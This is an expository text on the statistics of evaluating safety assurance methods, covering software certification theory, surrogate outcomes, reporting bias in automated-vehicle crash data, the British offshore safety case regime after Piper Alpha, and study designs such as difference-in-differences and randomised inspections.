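Certifiers approve airliners after perhaps a thousand test flights, although the type may go on to make 100 million flights or more. Rushby, writing with Littlewood and Strigini, offers a theory of why this can be rational. Software does not wear out, so a program with no dangerous faults will never fail dangerously, however long it runs. Reviews and tests can give certifiers confidence that the program has no such faults, which the theory expresses as a probability, p_nf. If the program does have a fault, it fails on any given flight with probability p_F|f. The probability that it survives n independent flights is:

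p_srv(n) = p_nf + (1 − p_nf) × (1 − p_F|f)^n

A fault-free program always survives, so the probability of surviving any number of flights is at least p_nf, the probability that the program is fault-free. The chance that a program is faulty but happens not to fail adds to this, and it shrinks towards zero as flights accumulate. Suppose p_nf is 0.99 and a faulty program fails once in a million flights. The probability of survival is 0.994 over a million flights and 0.99 over 100 million, and it never falls below 0.99. By contrast, a program known only to fail once in a billion flights has a survival probability of about 0.90 over 100 million flights, and this keeps falling with more flights.

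Certifiers also want protection in case the software does have a fault, and this has to come from experience. Using the least favourable assumption about p_F|f, Rushby and his co-authors find that when p_nf is above 0.9, the probability of survival stays well above p_nf if the flights already completed exceed one tenth of the total. A thousand test flights are far fewer than a tenth of 100 million, but certifiers initially need confidence only in the first few months.

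Suppose that after 1,000 test flights, 15 aircraft make 8,100 flights in the first six months. The test flights are then more than a tenth of the 9,100 total. If a larger fleet makes 54,000 flights in the next six months, the total rises to 63,100, and the first 9,100 are again more than a tenth of it. Each period without failures supports confidence in a larger number of later flights, provided that the fleet does not grow too fast and somebody watches for failures.

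Finding out whether a standard really delivers a high p_nf is much harder. An optimist might think that software built to the standard has a p_nf of 0.99, while a sceptic thinks it is 0.90. The test is most sensitive if every faulty type of aircraft would fail at some point in n flights. In that case, the optimist gives a clean record a probability of 0.99 and the sceptic gives it 0.90, so one clean type favours the optimist by only 1.1 to 1. Favouring the optimist by 20 to 1 takes about 32 independent clean types, since 1.1³² is about 21. If half the faulty types would get through n flights without failing, it takes 65.

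A type that fails is much stronger evidence than a clean one. The sceptic gives a failure a probability of 0.10 and the optimist gives it 0.01, so it favours the sceptic by 10 to 1 and offsets about 24 clean types. Whether to count the 737 MAX therefore matters as much as the records of two dozen other types. Those types are not independent, because manufacturers reuse software and buy equipment from the same suppliers.

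Rushby and his co-authors suggest two ways to estimate p_nf. One is to ask certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given group of objectives might ever fail because of the flaws those objectives address. The other is to count the systems in service that have never failed in this way. They accept that both methods have weaknesses. Certifiers' answers are opinions, and there are few independent types of system to count. They would also ask certifiers whether the theory is plausible, but agreement would show that it describes how certifiers think, not that the standard prevents accidents.

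Littlewood and Strigini (2011) regard good development practice as evidence that software may be perfect, rather than evidence for any particular failure rate. Researchers could start to estimate p_nf, the probability that the software is perfect, if they knew how often properties that engineers had "proved" later turned out to be false, but nobody collects this information.

### When a more frequent event can stand in for accidents

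Researchers who cannot wait for enough accidents can instead count something more frequent. Common substitutes are leaks, software defects and near misses. A substitute is valid if a safety method's effect on it reliably predicts the method's effect on harm. The accidents of interest must therefore develop through the counted event. The method must also reduce dangerous instances of that event about as much as harmless ones, and it must not change the risk in ways the count would miss. The groups with and without the method must also detect and record the event in the same way.

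A correlation between a substitute measure and accidents does not show that a method that reduces one will reduce the other. Old platforms may have more gas leaks and more explosions than new ones, but a method that reduces leaks could still leave the number of explosions unchanged. Suppose a group of platforms has 100 leaks, 90 of them small and 10 large enough to feed a major explosion. If the method prevents half the small leaks and none of the large ones, the total falls to 55, and researchers report a 45 per cent improvement even though the risk of a major explosion is the same. Counting leaks can also understate a method's benefit. If a safety case leads the operator to remove sources of ignition, it may prevent half the explosions without preventing any leaks.

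Leaks are still attractive to count because a gas explosion has to begin with a release of gas. Researchers can improve the measure by counting only leaks above a certain size and recording separately whether they ignited. Leak counts cannot cover accidents that begin in other ways, such as a collision with a ship. Leak records have the same limitation when used as evidence about regulatory regimes.

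#### Defects in software

Researchers can count defects before anyone gets hurt, but defects differ enormously in how often they cause a failure. Butler and Finelli reproduce data from an experiment by Nagel and Skrivan, who measured how often a program failed as they removed its bugs. With two bugs removed, the program failed on about 10.7 per cent of inputs. Removing the third cut the failure rate by a factor of about 41, to 0.26 per cent, while removing the fourth cut it by about a fifth, to 0.21 per cent. Each correction would have lowered a defect count by one, despite the difference in their effects on reliability.

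The number of faults in a large system is a poor guide to its reliability, because some faults cause errors far more often than others. According to Littlewood and Strigini, about a third of the faults in some large systems each caused errors only about once in 5,000 years of execution. A hundred such faults would together cause an error about once in 50 years. A single fault that causes an error every year would cause 50 times as many errors as all hundred combined, but a defect count would treat it as equal to any one of them. Testing tends to reveal the frequent faults first, so later fixes increasingly remove faults that users would hardly ever have met. In one command and control system, the total testing time was almost 12 times as long at the 130th failure as at the 40th, but the estimated mean time to failure was less than four times as long.

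Defects are more useful for comparing the levels of a standard, because a higher level should leave fewer of them. Andy German used static analysis (examining code without running it) on software for the Lockheed C-130J, a military transport aircraft. Daniels reports that German found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Level A and Level B software. The programming language seemed to matter more. Anomaly rates were consistently high in C and lowest in SPARK, which had one anomaly per 250 lines.

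German's result counts against the view that Level A makes software better than Level B does, and it bears on McDermid's proposal that higher levels should remove more uncertainty. But it is weak evidence that the additional work is useless. The sample may have been too small to show a significant difference, and Daniels gives no sample size or confidence interval. Anomalies may also be harmless in operation. In DO-178C, Level A adds only two objectives to Level B's 69, along with more independent checking, so researchers might expect the difference to be small. Daniels says there is no public evidence on the defect rate achieved at Level A, and proposes an experiment in which teams verify the same software to different levels.

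Companies also count defects differently. In an example from Graydon and Holloway, one company records every defect it finds, while another records only those it finds after unit testing, which tests individual parts of a program. Suppose each company finds 200 defects, 120 of them by the end of unit testing. The first would record 200 and the second 80, although their software was equally faulty.

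#### Near misses

Researchers can learn more from a near miss than from the absence of an accident. The Boeing 777 incident showed that a fault could upset an airliner in flight, which a count of lost aircraft would not reveal. When the last safeguard prevents an accident, the near miss can also show that earlier safeguards are failing. But someone has to decide that an event was nearly an accident, and whether they report it depends on their training, the reporting form and whether they expect to be blamed.

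### When better reporting looks like worse safety

A safety assurance method may change how often incidents are reported as well as how often they happen. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 incidents a year and staff report 20 per cent of them, so the hospital records 200. It then introduces a safety case, and the number of incidents falls by 30 per cent, to 700. The work also makes staff more alert and more willing to report, and the reporting rate doubles to 40 per cent. The hospital now records 280 incidents, 40 per cent more than before, although its patients are safer. If staff had instead become afraid to report, recorded incidents could have fallen even if more incidents were happening.

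Researchers can guard against differences in reporting by estimating each group's reporting rate from a source that does not depend on staff, such as automatic equipment logs. They can also count events that are hard to overlook or hide, such as deaths. However, independent records may not exist, and serious events are rarer.

In the United States, crash counts can depend heavily on reporting rules. Since 2021, companies have had to report crashes of automated vehicles to the federal government, initially including any physical contact, however slight. Human drivers typically have to report a crash to the police only if the damage exceeds about $1,000, and they often fail to report even those crashes. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, examined the federal reports from July 2021 to December 2024. Many companies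 had reported the same incident more than once, so 1,692 records described only 977 incidents. The researchers removed incidents that did not belong in the comparison with human drivers, such as scrapes in car parks, which left 736.

The three researchers then read the descriptions and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. Including doubtful cases, 22 per cent of the 736 incidents met this standard. Comparing all 736 with police records of human crashes would have made the automated vehicles' crash rate look about four and a half times as high as it was on a comparable definition. The judgement is subjective, and two of the three researchers had to agree on each case. They warn that coding reports this way will not be feasible as the number of incidents grows.

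In June 2025 the government raised the threshold for reporting crashes, bringing it closer to the one for human drivers. The number of reports of minor crashes should therefore fall even if the cars drive as before. Anyone who compared reports from before and after the change without accounting for it would attribute the drop to whatever safety measure the companies had introduced at the time.

Researchers can define a crash consistently and still confuse the number of crashes with the number of vehicles that crashed. According to Waymo, the United States had about 5.9 million police-reported crashes in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A driverless fleet counts its own vehicles, so researchers have to compare it with the higher figure. If they used the lower one, a fleet as safe as human drivers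 would appear to crash about 75 per cent more often.

### What becomes countable as exposure grows

Driverless cars illustrate rare-event statistics well because their total mileage has grown so quickly. Waymo's first large published comparison covered 7.1 million miles without a human driver, and its cars had driven 271.3 million such miles by June 2026. The comparisons are between driverless cars and human drivers, so they do not isolate the effect of Waymo's safety case. Isolating it would require comparing fleets developed with different safety assurance methods, and most companies publish few or no figures for miles driven.

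The table shows the expected number of crashes for human drivers over three distances, using the benchmark rates Waymo published for June 2026. The same rates are used for the earlier distances, although the mix of cities was different then. The fatal crash rate is a round number chosen for illustration.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Expected in 7.1 million miles | Expected in 56.7 million | Expected in 271.3 million |
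|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 27 | 214 | 1,023 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 1.61 | 11 | 91 | 437 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 1.5 | 12 | 57 |
| Death (assumed) | 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.6 | 2.7 |

When the benchmark crash rate is well known, researchers can detect a halving once they expect about 26 events. At 7.1 million miles, only crashes with any injury reach this number. Crashes with an airbag deployment pass it by 56.7 million miles, and those with a serious injury by 271.3 million. Larger reductions can be detected in fewer miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) recounts that at 7.1 million miles, Kusano and colleagues found 80 per cent fewer vehicles in crashes with a reported injury and 55 per cent fewer in police-reported crashes. At 56.7 million miles, they could divide the crashes into eleven types and also compare serious injuries, which eWeek's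 *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* puts at 85 per cent fewer.

As Waymo's cars have driven more miles, this last estimate has changed little but become far more precise. If human drivers would have had about 12 serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles and Waymo's cars had 2, the 95 per cent interval for the reduction is about 40 to 98 per cent. By June 2026, Waymo reported a reduction of 95 per cent, or 55 fewer crashes, which implies that its cars had about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. The interval is now roughly 85 to 99 per cent.

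Dividing the data by city makes the crash counts small again. Waymo reports a 100 per cent reduction in serious-injury crashes in both Los Angeles and the Atlanta area, because it had none in either. In Los Angeles, human drivers would have had about 10 over the same distance, and the chance of seeing none at the human rate is less than 1 in 10,000. In Atlanta, they would have had about 1.9, and the chance of seeing none is 15 per cent. The Los Angeles result is strong evidence of an improvement, but the Atlanta result is compatible with no improvement.

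Some types of crash are still too rare to compare reliably. Over 271.3 million miles, the benchmark predicts 13 head-on crashes with an airbag deployment and Waymo had 9, a difference that could easily be chance. Researchers who examine many types should name the important ones beforehand. If they test eleven independent types at the 5 per cent level and the cars crash at the same rates as human drivers, they have a 43 per cent chance of finding at least one statistically significant difference.

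The reductions in the more frequent outcomes are too large to be explained by differences in reporting. Waymo raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that drivers are thought not to report. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction would be 74 per cent instead of 82. Teoh and colleagues used a different method and found 68 per cent fewer police-reportable crashes. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. Both analyses depend on Waymo's own figures for miles driven.

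Where companies do not publish their mileage, researchers can still compare the mix of crashes. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* does this for every company that files federal reports, but the method cannot show whether the total crash rate has gone up or down. Such comparisons are easy to misinterpret, as Waymo's data show. Rear-end crashes make up about 17 per cent of the injury crashes predicted for human drivers and 48 per cent of Waymo's. Yet Waymo had 88 of them where the benchmark predicts 169, so their rate fell by almost half, and their share rose because other types fell even more.

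Deaths remain the hardest outcome to count. At the assumed human rate of one fatal crash per 100 million miles, a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have a 7 per cent chance of covering 271.3 million miles without a fatal crash. Researchers would need about 2.6 billion miles to detect a halving of that rate. Reaching that total would take another 11 years at the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported in an earlier update. If driverless cars prevented nine in ten fatal crashes, about 600 million miles would be enough, which would take less than two more years at the same pace.

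## Estimating what would have happened without the method

The counterfactual is what would have happened to the same systems without the method. No record contains it, so researchers need a substitute, such as the same oil platforms in earlier years or similar platforms without safety cases. Each substitute depends on an assumption, and if that assumption is wrong, the estimate can be wrong too.

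### Industries adopt safety cases after their worst years

The easiest substitute is the period before the method was introduced. Its main fault is that the starting date is rarely arbitrary. Barrell (1992), in *Control of Major Hazards Offshore*, observed that it often takes a major accident to make industry and government notice gaps in regulation. He was then head of the offshore division at the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's safety regulator. If a disaster prompts the change, the "before" period includes that disaster.

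Suppose 1,000 industries each average 2 catastrophic accidents a decade, and accidents occur independently. By bad luck alone, about 143 industries will have 4 or more in a given decade. Suppose only those 143 adopt safety cases, and safety cases have no effect.

| Industries | Number | Average accidents in the decade before | Average in the decade after | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt (4 or more accidents) | 143 | 4.5 | 2.0 | −56% |
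| Do not adopt (3 or fewer) | 857 | 1.6 | 2.0 | +27% |
| All | 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0 |

The adopters' accidents fall by 56 per cent because their luck returns to normal, an effect statisticians call regression to the mean. Comparing them with the other industries makes the error worse. Accidents in those industries rise over the same period, so safety cases seem to have reversed a general deterioration.

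In reality, some industries are more dangerous than others, which reduces the error but doesn't remove it. If half the industries average 1 accident a decade and half average 3, most adopters come from the more dangerous half. Their average falls from 4.9 accidents a decade to 2.9, a drop of 40 per cent, even if the method has no effect.

Leaving out the bad decade does not solve the problem either. An industry that had not yet adopted safety cases must have had a fairly quiet decade before the bad one, or it would have adopted them earlier. Comparing the quiet decade with the one after adoption would make safety cases look harmful. A better remedy is to measure something that did not prompt the change, such as small leaks on platforms other than the one that exploded.

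The 1988 explosion on Piper Alpha, a North Sea platform, killed 167 people and is an extreme case because it alone prompted the whole reform. Britain had been producing oil and gas offshore for about 20 years by then, and it has had no platform disaster on that scale in the 38 years since. If the risk per year had never changed, a single disaster in those 58 years would have had about a one in three chance of falling in the first 20. Even that calculation overstates the evidence for the reform, because the disaster determined when the "before" period ended and so was certain to fall within it.

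### A predicted fall of 70 per cent

The best-known figure for the British offshore regime, a 70 per cent reduction in risk, is a prediction from HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995). HSE took 13 installations whose safety cases gave the risk of death before and after planned improvements. The operators' calculations implied 4 deaths a year across them before the work and 1.19 afterwards. Nobody had observed a fall in deaths, and much of the work was still to come. Oil & Gas Journal's *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* later reported the figure as a reduction already achieved "through the safety case regime".

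Three old platforms account for 82 per cent of the predicted reduction. Their owners were modifying them heavily, partly for commercial reasons. For the other ten installations, the same data imply a fall of a little over half.

The starting figure also looks too high for the whole industry. The 13 installations had about 8 per cent of the offshore workforce, so the same risk everywhere would mean 50 deaths a year, equivalent to a Piper Alpha about every three years. Either these installations were unusually dangerous or the operators overestimated the initial risk. HSE argues that many errors cancel out when the same people calculate both figures. This is true of an error that doubles both figures, but not of excessive optimism about what new fire protection will achieve.

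HSE was careful not to give the regulations all the credit. Lord Cullen's public inquiry into the disaster published its report in 1990, the regulations came into force in May 1993, and every installation needed an accepted safety case by the end of November 1995. Much else changed in those years. The government required emergency shutdown valves on pipelines in 1989, and HSE took over responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy. Researchers at Aberdeen University estimated that by the end of 1995 the industry had spent between £2.3 billion and £2.6 billion on safety in response to the disaster and the inquiry. They attributed only about half of this to the safety case regulations.

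The same researchers interviewed managers at 21 companies. Nine companies said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety. Ten of the other 12 named the Cullen report as the main influence. One respondent called the arrival of the regulations a "happy coincidence".

Some operators also probably began improving their platforms well before they had to in 1993, because the inquiry had discussed safety cases in detail. A study that took 1993 as its starting point would count those improvements as part of the old regime, and so underestimate the new regime's effect. This error is in the opposite direction to the one caused by regression to the mean, and nobody knows which is larger.

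There is good evidence that the process changed particular installations. During HSE's assessments, one operator replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform and others improved fire protection on escape routes. HSE refused none of the 225 safety cases for existing installations, but it accepted many only after operators had committed to major improvements. Some of these changes might have happened anyway, and the examples don't show how many accidents the changes prevented.

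### What happened to gas and oil leaks

British records of hydrocarbon releases (leaks of oil or gas) provide the best outcome data. *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, by Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, counts 4,294 releases between 1992 and 2012: 192 major, 2,003 significant and 2,099 minor. Major releases fell from an average of 19 in 1997/98 to 3.6 in 2011/12, a drop of about 80 per cent. Minor releases fluctuated without a similar steady decline. The fall in major releases is the most encouraging figure in the British evidence, because they are the most likely to feed an explosion.

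Oil and gas production also peaked in 1999 and then declined, so the raw counts partly reflect less activity. The three economists fitted a regression model to releases from 1995 to 2011, adjusting for the number of installations and their type, age, location and water depth. On average, releases fell by 3.2 per cent a year, which compounds to about 40 per cent over the period. The paper also gives 21 per cent for the whole period, but this seems to come from misreading a fall of 0.21 releases a year as a percentage.

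The regression cannot show how much of the fall is due to safety cases. The regime was already in force or being phased in throughout the period, and there is no comparison group. Steadily improving technology would have produced the same downward trend even if safety cases had done nothing.

The timing does not suggest a simple effect either. Acheampong and colleagues estimated each year separately and found that the release rate stayed within 8 per cent of its 1995 level from 1996 to 2004. It then fell, and was about 40 per cent below that level from 2008 to 2010. (Their estimate for 2011 is 4.7 times the 1995 level, which does not fit the raw counts and probably reflects a fault in the data or the model.) A regime introduced in 1993 could take 12 years to reduce leaks, but researchers would need evidence of why it took so long.

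More recent changes fit the dates better. HSE's *Offshore hydrocarbon releases 2001-2008* describes targets for reducing major and significant releases from 2001/02. New regulations took effect in April 2006. They cut the number of safety case submissions over a typical platform's 25-year life from about 16 to 6, which freed staff for inspections, according to HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005 (SI 2005/3117) Post Implementation Review* (2020). Someone who carelessly compared leaks before and after 2006 could therefore conclude that fewer safety case submissions led to fewer leaks.

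When the economists added the oil price to their main model, the estimated fall shrank from 3.2 to 0.8 per cent a year and was no longer statistically significant. Oil prices rose during much of the period, so the model could not easily separate their influence from a steady trend, and the result does not show that they caused the fall.

Later official reviews relied mainly on opinion. For *Post Implementation Review (PIR) of The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive)* (Burger, 2019), HSE surveyed and interviewed operators, workers' safety representatives and its own inspectors. Most considered safety cases the most effective way to control major hazards offshore, and HSE concluded that the regime was still "fit for purpose". These people would probably notice if safety cases were useless. But the regime was by then a quarter of a century old, so many of them would have had no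 other British regime to compare it with, and the inspectors were judging a system they ran.

### What Norway and the United States can add

Researchers could compare offshore safety in one country with offshore safety in a second country that had different rules during the same years. Changes that affected both countries, such as shifts in the price of oil or better gas detectors, would then largely cancel out.

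Norway is the most natural comparison because its platforms operate in the same sea. According to Sujan and Habli, safety cases are in common use there, so the comparison could show whether one version of the approach works better than another, but not what would happen without it.

The American regime differed more from Britain's. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, an independent panel reviewed the lessons for Britain and found that the British regime already had key features that the American one had lacked. However, the panel was comparing rules, which doesn't show whether accident rates differed. A single disaster in each country, in 1988 in Britain and in 2010 in the United States, is also weak evidence about those rates. More frequent events, such as leaks, would give a better comparison if researchers could account for differences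 in how the two countries define a reportable leak and in their mix of shallow and deep wells.

Comparing Britain with a country that does not require safety cases can understate their effect, because multinational companies may use them in both. Fifteen of the 16 operating companies in HSE's 1995 evaluation said that the British regulations had benefited their operations overseas, and three large ones applied a safety case approach worldwide. Suppose safety cases reduce leaks by 30 per cent, and half the American platforms have adopted them voluntarily. For every 100 leaks that each country would have had without safety cases, Britain would have 70 and the United States 85, so the comparison would show a reduction of only 18 per cent.

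Dangerous equipment can also move between countries. One owner withdrew a drilling rig's safety case after HSE questioned whether the risks were tolerable, and stopped offering the rig for work in Britain. If the rig went to another country, Britain's safety record would improve and the other country's might get worse, even though the rig was as dangerous as before.

The European Union offers a more promising comparison. In response to the American disaster, it adopted an offshore safety directive in 2013, based largely on the British regime. Because its member states were not reacting to a recent run of accidents of their own, the comparison avoids much of the regression to the mean. Researchers would still need an outcome that occurs often and was recorded the same way before and after each country changed its rules.

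### Three ways to improve on before and after

#### Interrupted time series

An interrupted time series uses the trend before a change, as well as the average. Suppose a country has 300 leaks in the first year and 10 fewer each year after that, and introduces safety cases after five years. It averages 280 leaks a year in the first five years and 230 in the next five. A simple comparison shows an 18 per cent improvement, even though leaks have merely continued to fall at the old pace. The standard model avoids this mistake:

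rate = a + b × t + c × after + d × (t − T) × after

t is time, T is the date of the change, and "after" is 0 before that date and 1 from then on. b is the old trend, c is any sudden jump, and d is any change in the slope. In the example, c and d are zero.

The model assumes that the old trend would have continued, and that nothing else changed the rate at about the same time. It also needs a clear start date for the method and enough observations before and after it. The British release data begin too late to show the old trend. HSE's *Accident Statistics for Fixed Offshore Units on the UK Continental Shelf* would be a better source, because the series begins in 1980 and covers over 6,400 incidents up to 2003. Researchers could leave out 1988 to 1995 as a transition period, and should exclude Piper Alpha's own incidents throughout. They would still have to check whether incident reporting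 changed when HSE took over as regulator.

#### Difference-in-differences

Difference-in-differences estimates the effect of a safety assurance method by subtracting the change in a comparison group from the change in the group that adopted the method. It assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the method both groups would have changed by the same amount. The groups can start at different levels, because constant differences between them cancel out.

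Researchers can check whether the two groups moved together in earlier years. A good match supports the assumption that the trends would have stayed parallel but cannot prove it, and the check has little statistical power when accidents are rare. The assumption fails for the 1,000 imaginary industries because researchers had in effect sorted them by how lucky they had been, so accidents were bound to fall among the adopters and rise among the others.

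#### Staggered introduction

If sites adopt a method at different times, those still waiting can serve as the comparison for those that have started. This works only if the adoption dates don't depend on how each site's risk was about to change, and sites don't benefit before their official start. Researchers should avoid using early adopters as the comparison for later ones. If the benefit grows over several years, the early adopters are still improving, and the method will look less effective than it is.

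HSE accepted 225 safety cases over two and a half years, which was a staggered introduction of sorts. At roughly 215 releases a year, about 540 would have occurred in that period. If half of them happened before the installation's safety case was accepted and half after, each group would contain about 270, enough to detect a reduction of a quarter. But the acceptance date is a poor starting point for measuring the effect, because operators had been working on their installations for years by then. The worst installations may also have taken longest to satisfy the regulator.

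Assessing the safety cases in random order would have dealt with that last problem. A regulator that cannot assess every safety case at once has to choose some order anyway, so randomizing it would take little extra effort. But a random order may be hard to defend if the regulator already knows which installations are the most dangerous.

### A study of infusion pumps

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on infusion pumps offers a better opportunity to estimate what would have happened without the method, because pumps are numerous and harm is fairly frequent. The guidance had still not been evaluated when Sujan and Habli wrote in 2021. It recommends that manufacturers write an assurance case for the premarket notification, or 510(k) submission, that they file before selling a new model.

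An interrupted time series of all pump incidents would be a weak design. The FDA acted because of a large number of reports, so the number might have fallen anyway, but publicity could also have encouraged hospitals to report more. The guidance would also take years to affect most patients because it did not change the pumps hospitals already owned. If new models caused 30 per cent fewer incidents and hospitals replaced a tenth of their pumps each year, the overall rate would have fallen by only 12 per cent after four years.

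A better study would compare pump models in use at the same time. Researchers would recruit hospitals that use both older and newer pumps, and examine incidents from 2016 to 2020. They would count a pump as older if its manufacturer filed the submission before the 2010 draft, and as newer if after the 2014 final version. They would exclude pumps submitted in between, since some manufacturers may have followed the draft. Because the same staff report incidents with both kinds of pump in the same years, a general change in reporting habits would largely cancel out.

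The researchers classify each pump by its submission date, whether or not the manufacturer wrote an assurance case. If the most careful manufacturers were the most likely to follow the recommendation, their care would confound a direct comparison of pumps with and without assurance cases. Classifying by date, however, dilutes the estimated effect. If 10 per cent of the old models and 80 per cent of the new ones had an assurance case, the guidance changed practice for only 70 per cent of models. A 21 per cent reduction across all models would then imply a 30 per cent reduction where the guidance changed practice, provided that it had no other effect.

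Newer pumps might be safer for other reasons, such as better electronics or less wear. To help account for this, the researchers also compare old and new ventilators, split at the same dates. Ventilators are complex electronic devices used in the same hospitals, but the pump guidance does not apply to them. The numbers below are invented.

| Serious incidents per million hours of use | Old models | New models | New divided by old |
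|---|---|---|---|
| Infusion pumps | 10 | 6 | 0.60 |
| Ventilators | 5 | 4 | 0.80 |

Without the guidance, if pumps had improved by the same proportion as ventilators, new pumps would have had 8 incidents per million hours. The actual figure of 6 is 25 per cent lower. If pumps had instead improved by the same number of incidents per million hours as ventilators, the figure would have been 9, making the reduction 33 per cent. The researchers cannot tell from the data which assumption is right, so they have to choose one beforehand. Proportional change seems more plausible here because the two devices start from very different rates.

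To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 25 per cent reduction, the study needs about 380 serious incidents in each of the four groups. A direct comparison of old and new pumps would need about 190 in each of two groups, so using the ventilators quadruples the total number of incidents needed. Even these figures are too low, because all pumps of one model share its faults. If a few manufacturers supply most hospitals, one bad design could determine the result, and the number of independent models matters more than the number of incidents.

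The outcome should be serious harm to which the pump's behaviour, including its alarms and dose display, contributed. Reviewers would judge each incident without knowing when the manufacturer had submitted the model. Researchers can get hours of use from the pumps' electronic logs. Sujan and Habli suggest auditing these logs to see whether staff override warnings more often than the safety case assumed. This gives researchers a second outcome, which does not depend on anyone filing a report.

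Hospitals also affect the result through the drug libraries they load into "smart" pumps. Sujan and Habli give the example of doctors confused about drug concentrations because libraries do not follow a common standard. A hospital might introduce a better library along with its new pumps, so the researchers should record the library version in use at each incident. They could also check an outcome that pump design should hardly affect, such as infections where the needle enters the skin. If patients on new pumps had far fewer of these infections too, the hospitals were probably giving the new pumps to healthier patients or better wards.

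The study would still estimate the effect of the guidance as a whole. If manufacturers did more testing with nurses because of other advice in the same document, the researchers could not separate the effect of that testing from the effect of writing an assurance case.

Health software in England provides another natural experiment. Two National Health Service standards require safety cases for health information technology, but Sujan and Habli note that enforcement covers only systems that connect directly to the national infrastructure. Researchers could compare how incident rates changed in connected and unconnected systems after the standards took effect. This would estimate the effect of enforcement rather than of safety cases themselves, since some suppliers of unconnected systems may have written safety cases voluntarily. Connected and unconnected systems probably also do different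 jobs, so the case for parallel trends would be weaker than with old and new pumps.

### What a randomised study of inspections found

Random allocation removes the need to assume parallel trends, because only chance decides which group receives the method. California's workplace safety agency had been randomly choosing some workplaces in dangerous industries to inspect. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) matched 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that the agency could have chosen but did not.

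Injury rates at the inspected workplaces fell by 9.4 per cent relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 per cent. The researchers found no evidence that inspections reduced employment, sales, credit ratings or the firms' chances of survival. They took their injury data from workers' compensation claims instead of the logs that employers keep for inspectors. This was sensible, since an inspection may lead an employer to keep a more complete log.

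The study shows that researchers can measure the effect of safety regulation rigorously, but its result provides little evidence about safety cases. An inspector visits an existing workplace and can have a hazard corrected within days, whereas a safety case is supposed to influence design and management over many years. The study also compared inspected and uninspected workplaces under the same law, so it measured the value of additional enforcement, not of the regulations themselves.

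Injuries were also common enough to detect a change in their rate. By the usual calculation, detecting a 9.4 per cent reduction takes roughly 1,700 injuries in each group, or about four per workplace, and ordinary workplaces can reach that number within a few years. Detecting the same reduction in platform explosions would take more than a million installation-years. Regulators are also unlikely to exempt half of their nuclear power stations from writing safety cases to create a comparison group.

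Regulators could still randomise how closely they examine safety cases, or how often they check that operators are doing what they committed to in them. HSE could have done this in 2006, when the new regulations freed staff for inspections. If it had drawn lots to decide which platforms got the extra visits first, two or three years of leak records would probably have been enough to detect a drop of a quarter in leaks.

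## Separating the method from the safety culture of the organisations that adopt it

Regulators rarely choose at random which companies must write a safety case. Where they leave the choice to companies, the careful ones are probably the most likely to write one, so a comparison of accident rates mixes the effect of the safety case with the effect of the care. Safety culture can affect such a study in three ways, each of which calls for a different analysis. It may lead an organisation to adopt the method, which makes it a confounder. It may improve because of the method, which makes the improvement part of the effect. Or the method may work only where the culture is already good.

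### Culture as a reason for adopting safety cases

Suppose firms with a strong safety culture have 1 major accident per 1,000 installation-years, firms with a weak one have 4, and safety cases change neither rate. Strong-culture firms are more likely to adopt safety cases.

| | Share with a strong culture | Accidents, strong culture | Accidents, weak culture | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 80% | 1 | 4 | 1.6 |
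| Non-adopters | 30% | 1 | 4 | 3.1 |

The adopters' average is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.6, and the non-adopters' is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 4 = 3.1. The adopters have 48 per cent fewer accidents, although their safety cases have prevented none. Collecting more data would only make researchers more confident in the wrong conclusion. With 100,000 installation-years in each group, the expected totals would be 160 accidents among adopters and 310 among non-adopters, a difference of about seven standard deviations. Even a harmful method could look effective. If safety cases raised every adopter's accident rate by 20 per cent, the adopters would average 1.92, still 38 per cent below the non-adopters.

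Analysts can correct for culture by comparing firms only with others whose safety culture is equally strong. The rates are then equal, so the apparent benefit disappears.

### Culture as a result of writing them

Now suppose that only 30 per cent of the adopters had a strong culture at first, the same as everyone else, and that writing safety cases raised the figure to 80 per cent. Perhaps engineers who had to explain why a platform was safe began to ask harder questions, and managers got used to answering them. The accident figures are the same as in the table, but this time safety cases caused the 48 per cent reduction. Researchers who adjusted for culture would again find equal rates and wrongly conclude that safety cases were useless, because they would have removed the effect of the stronger culture that safety cases produced.

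A survey of culture after adoption cannot distinguish these two situations, because in both, 80 per cent of adopters and 30 per cent of other firms have a strong culture. Researchers have to measure culture before adoption and adjust for it. Suppose 60 per cent of adopters had a strong culture beforehand and 80 per cent afterwards, while the other firms stayed at 30 per cent. If the adopters' culture would not have improved anyway, they would have averaged 2.2 accidents without safety cases instead of 1.6, so safety cases reduced accidents by 27 per cent. It may also be hard to tell when adoption began, since British offshore operators probably started to change well before the law required them to.

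There is little evidence on how often safety cases improve culture. According to Sujan and Habli, a working group convened in 2013 by the Health Foundation, a British charity, suggested that they could do so in health care. The group was giving a professional opinion about a sector that had hardly used safety cases.

### Culture as a condition for their success

A safety case might help a careful firm and harm a careless one. Suppose it halves the accident rate where the culture is strong, from 1 to 0.5, and raises it by 10 per cent where the culture is weak, from 4 to 4.4, because managers there treat the finished document as proof that they can stop worrying. In an industry where 80 per cent of firms have a strong culture, the average rate falls from 1.6 to 1.28, a reduction of 20 per cent. In an industry where only 30 per cent do, it rises from 3.1 to 3.23.

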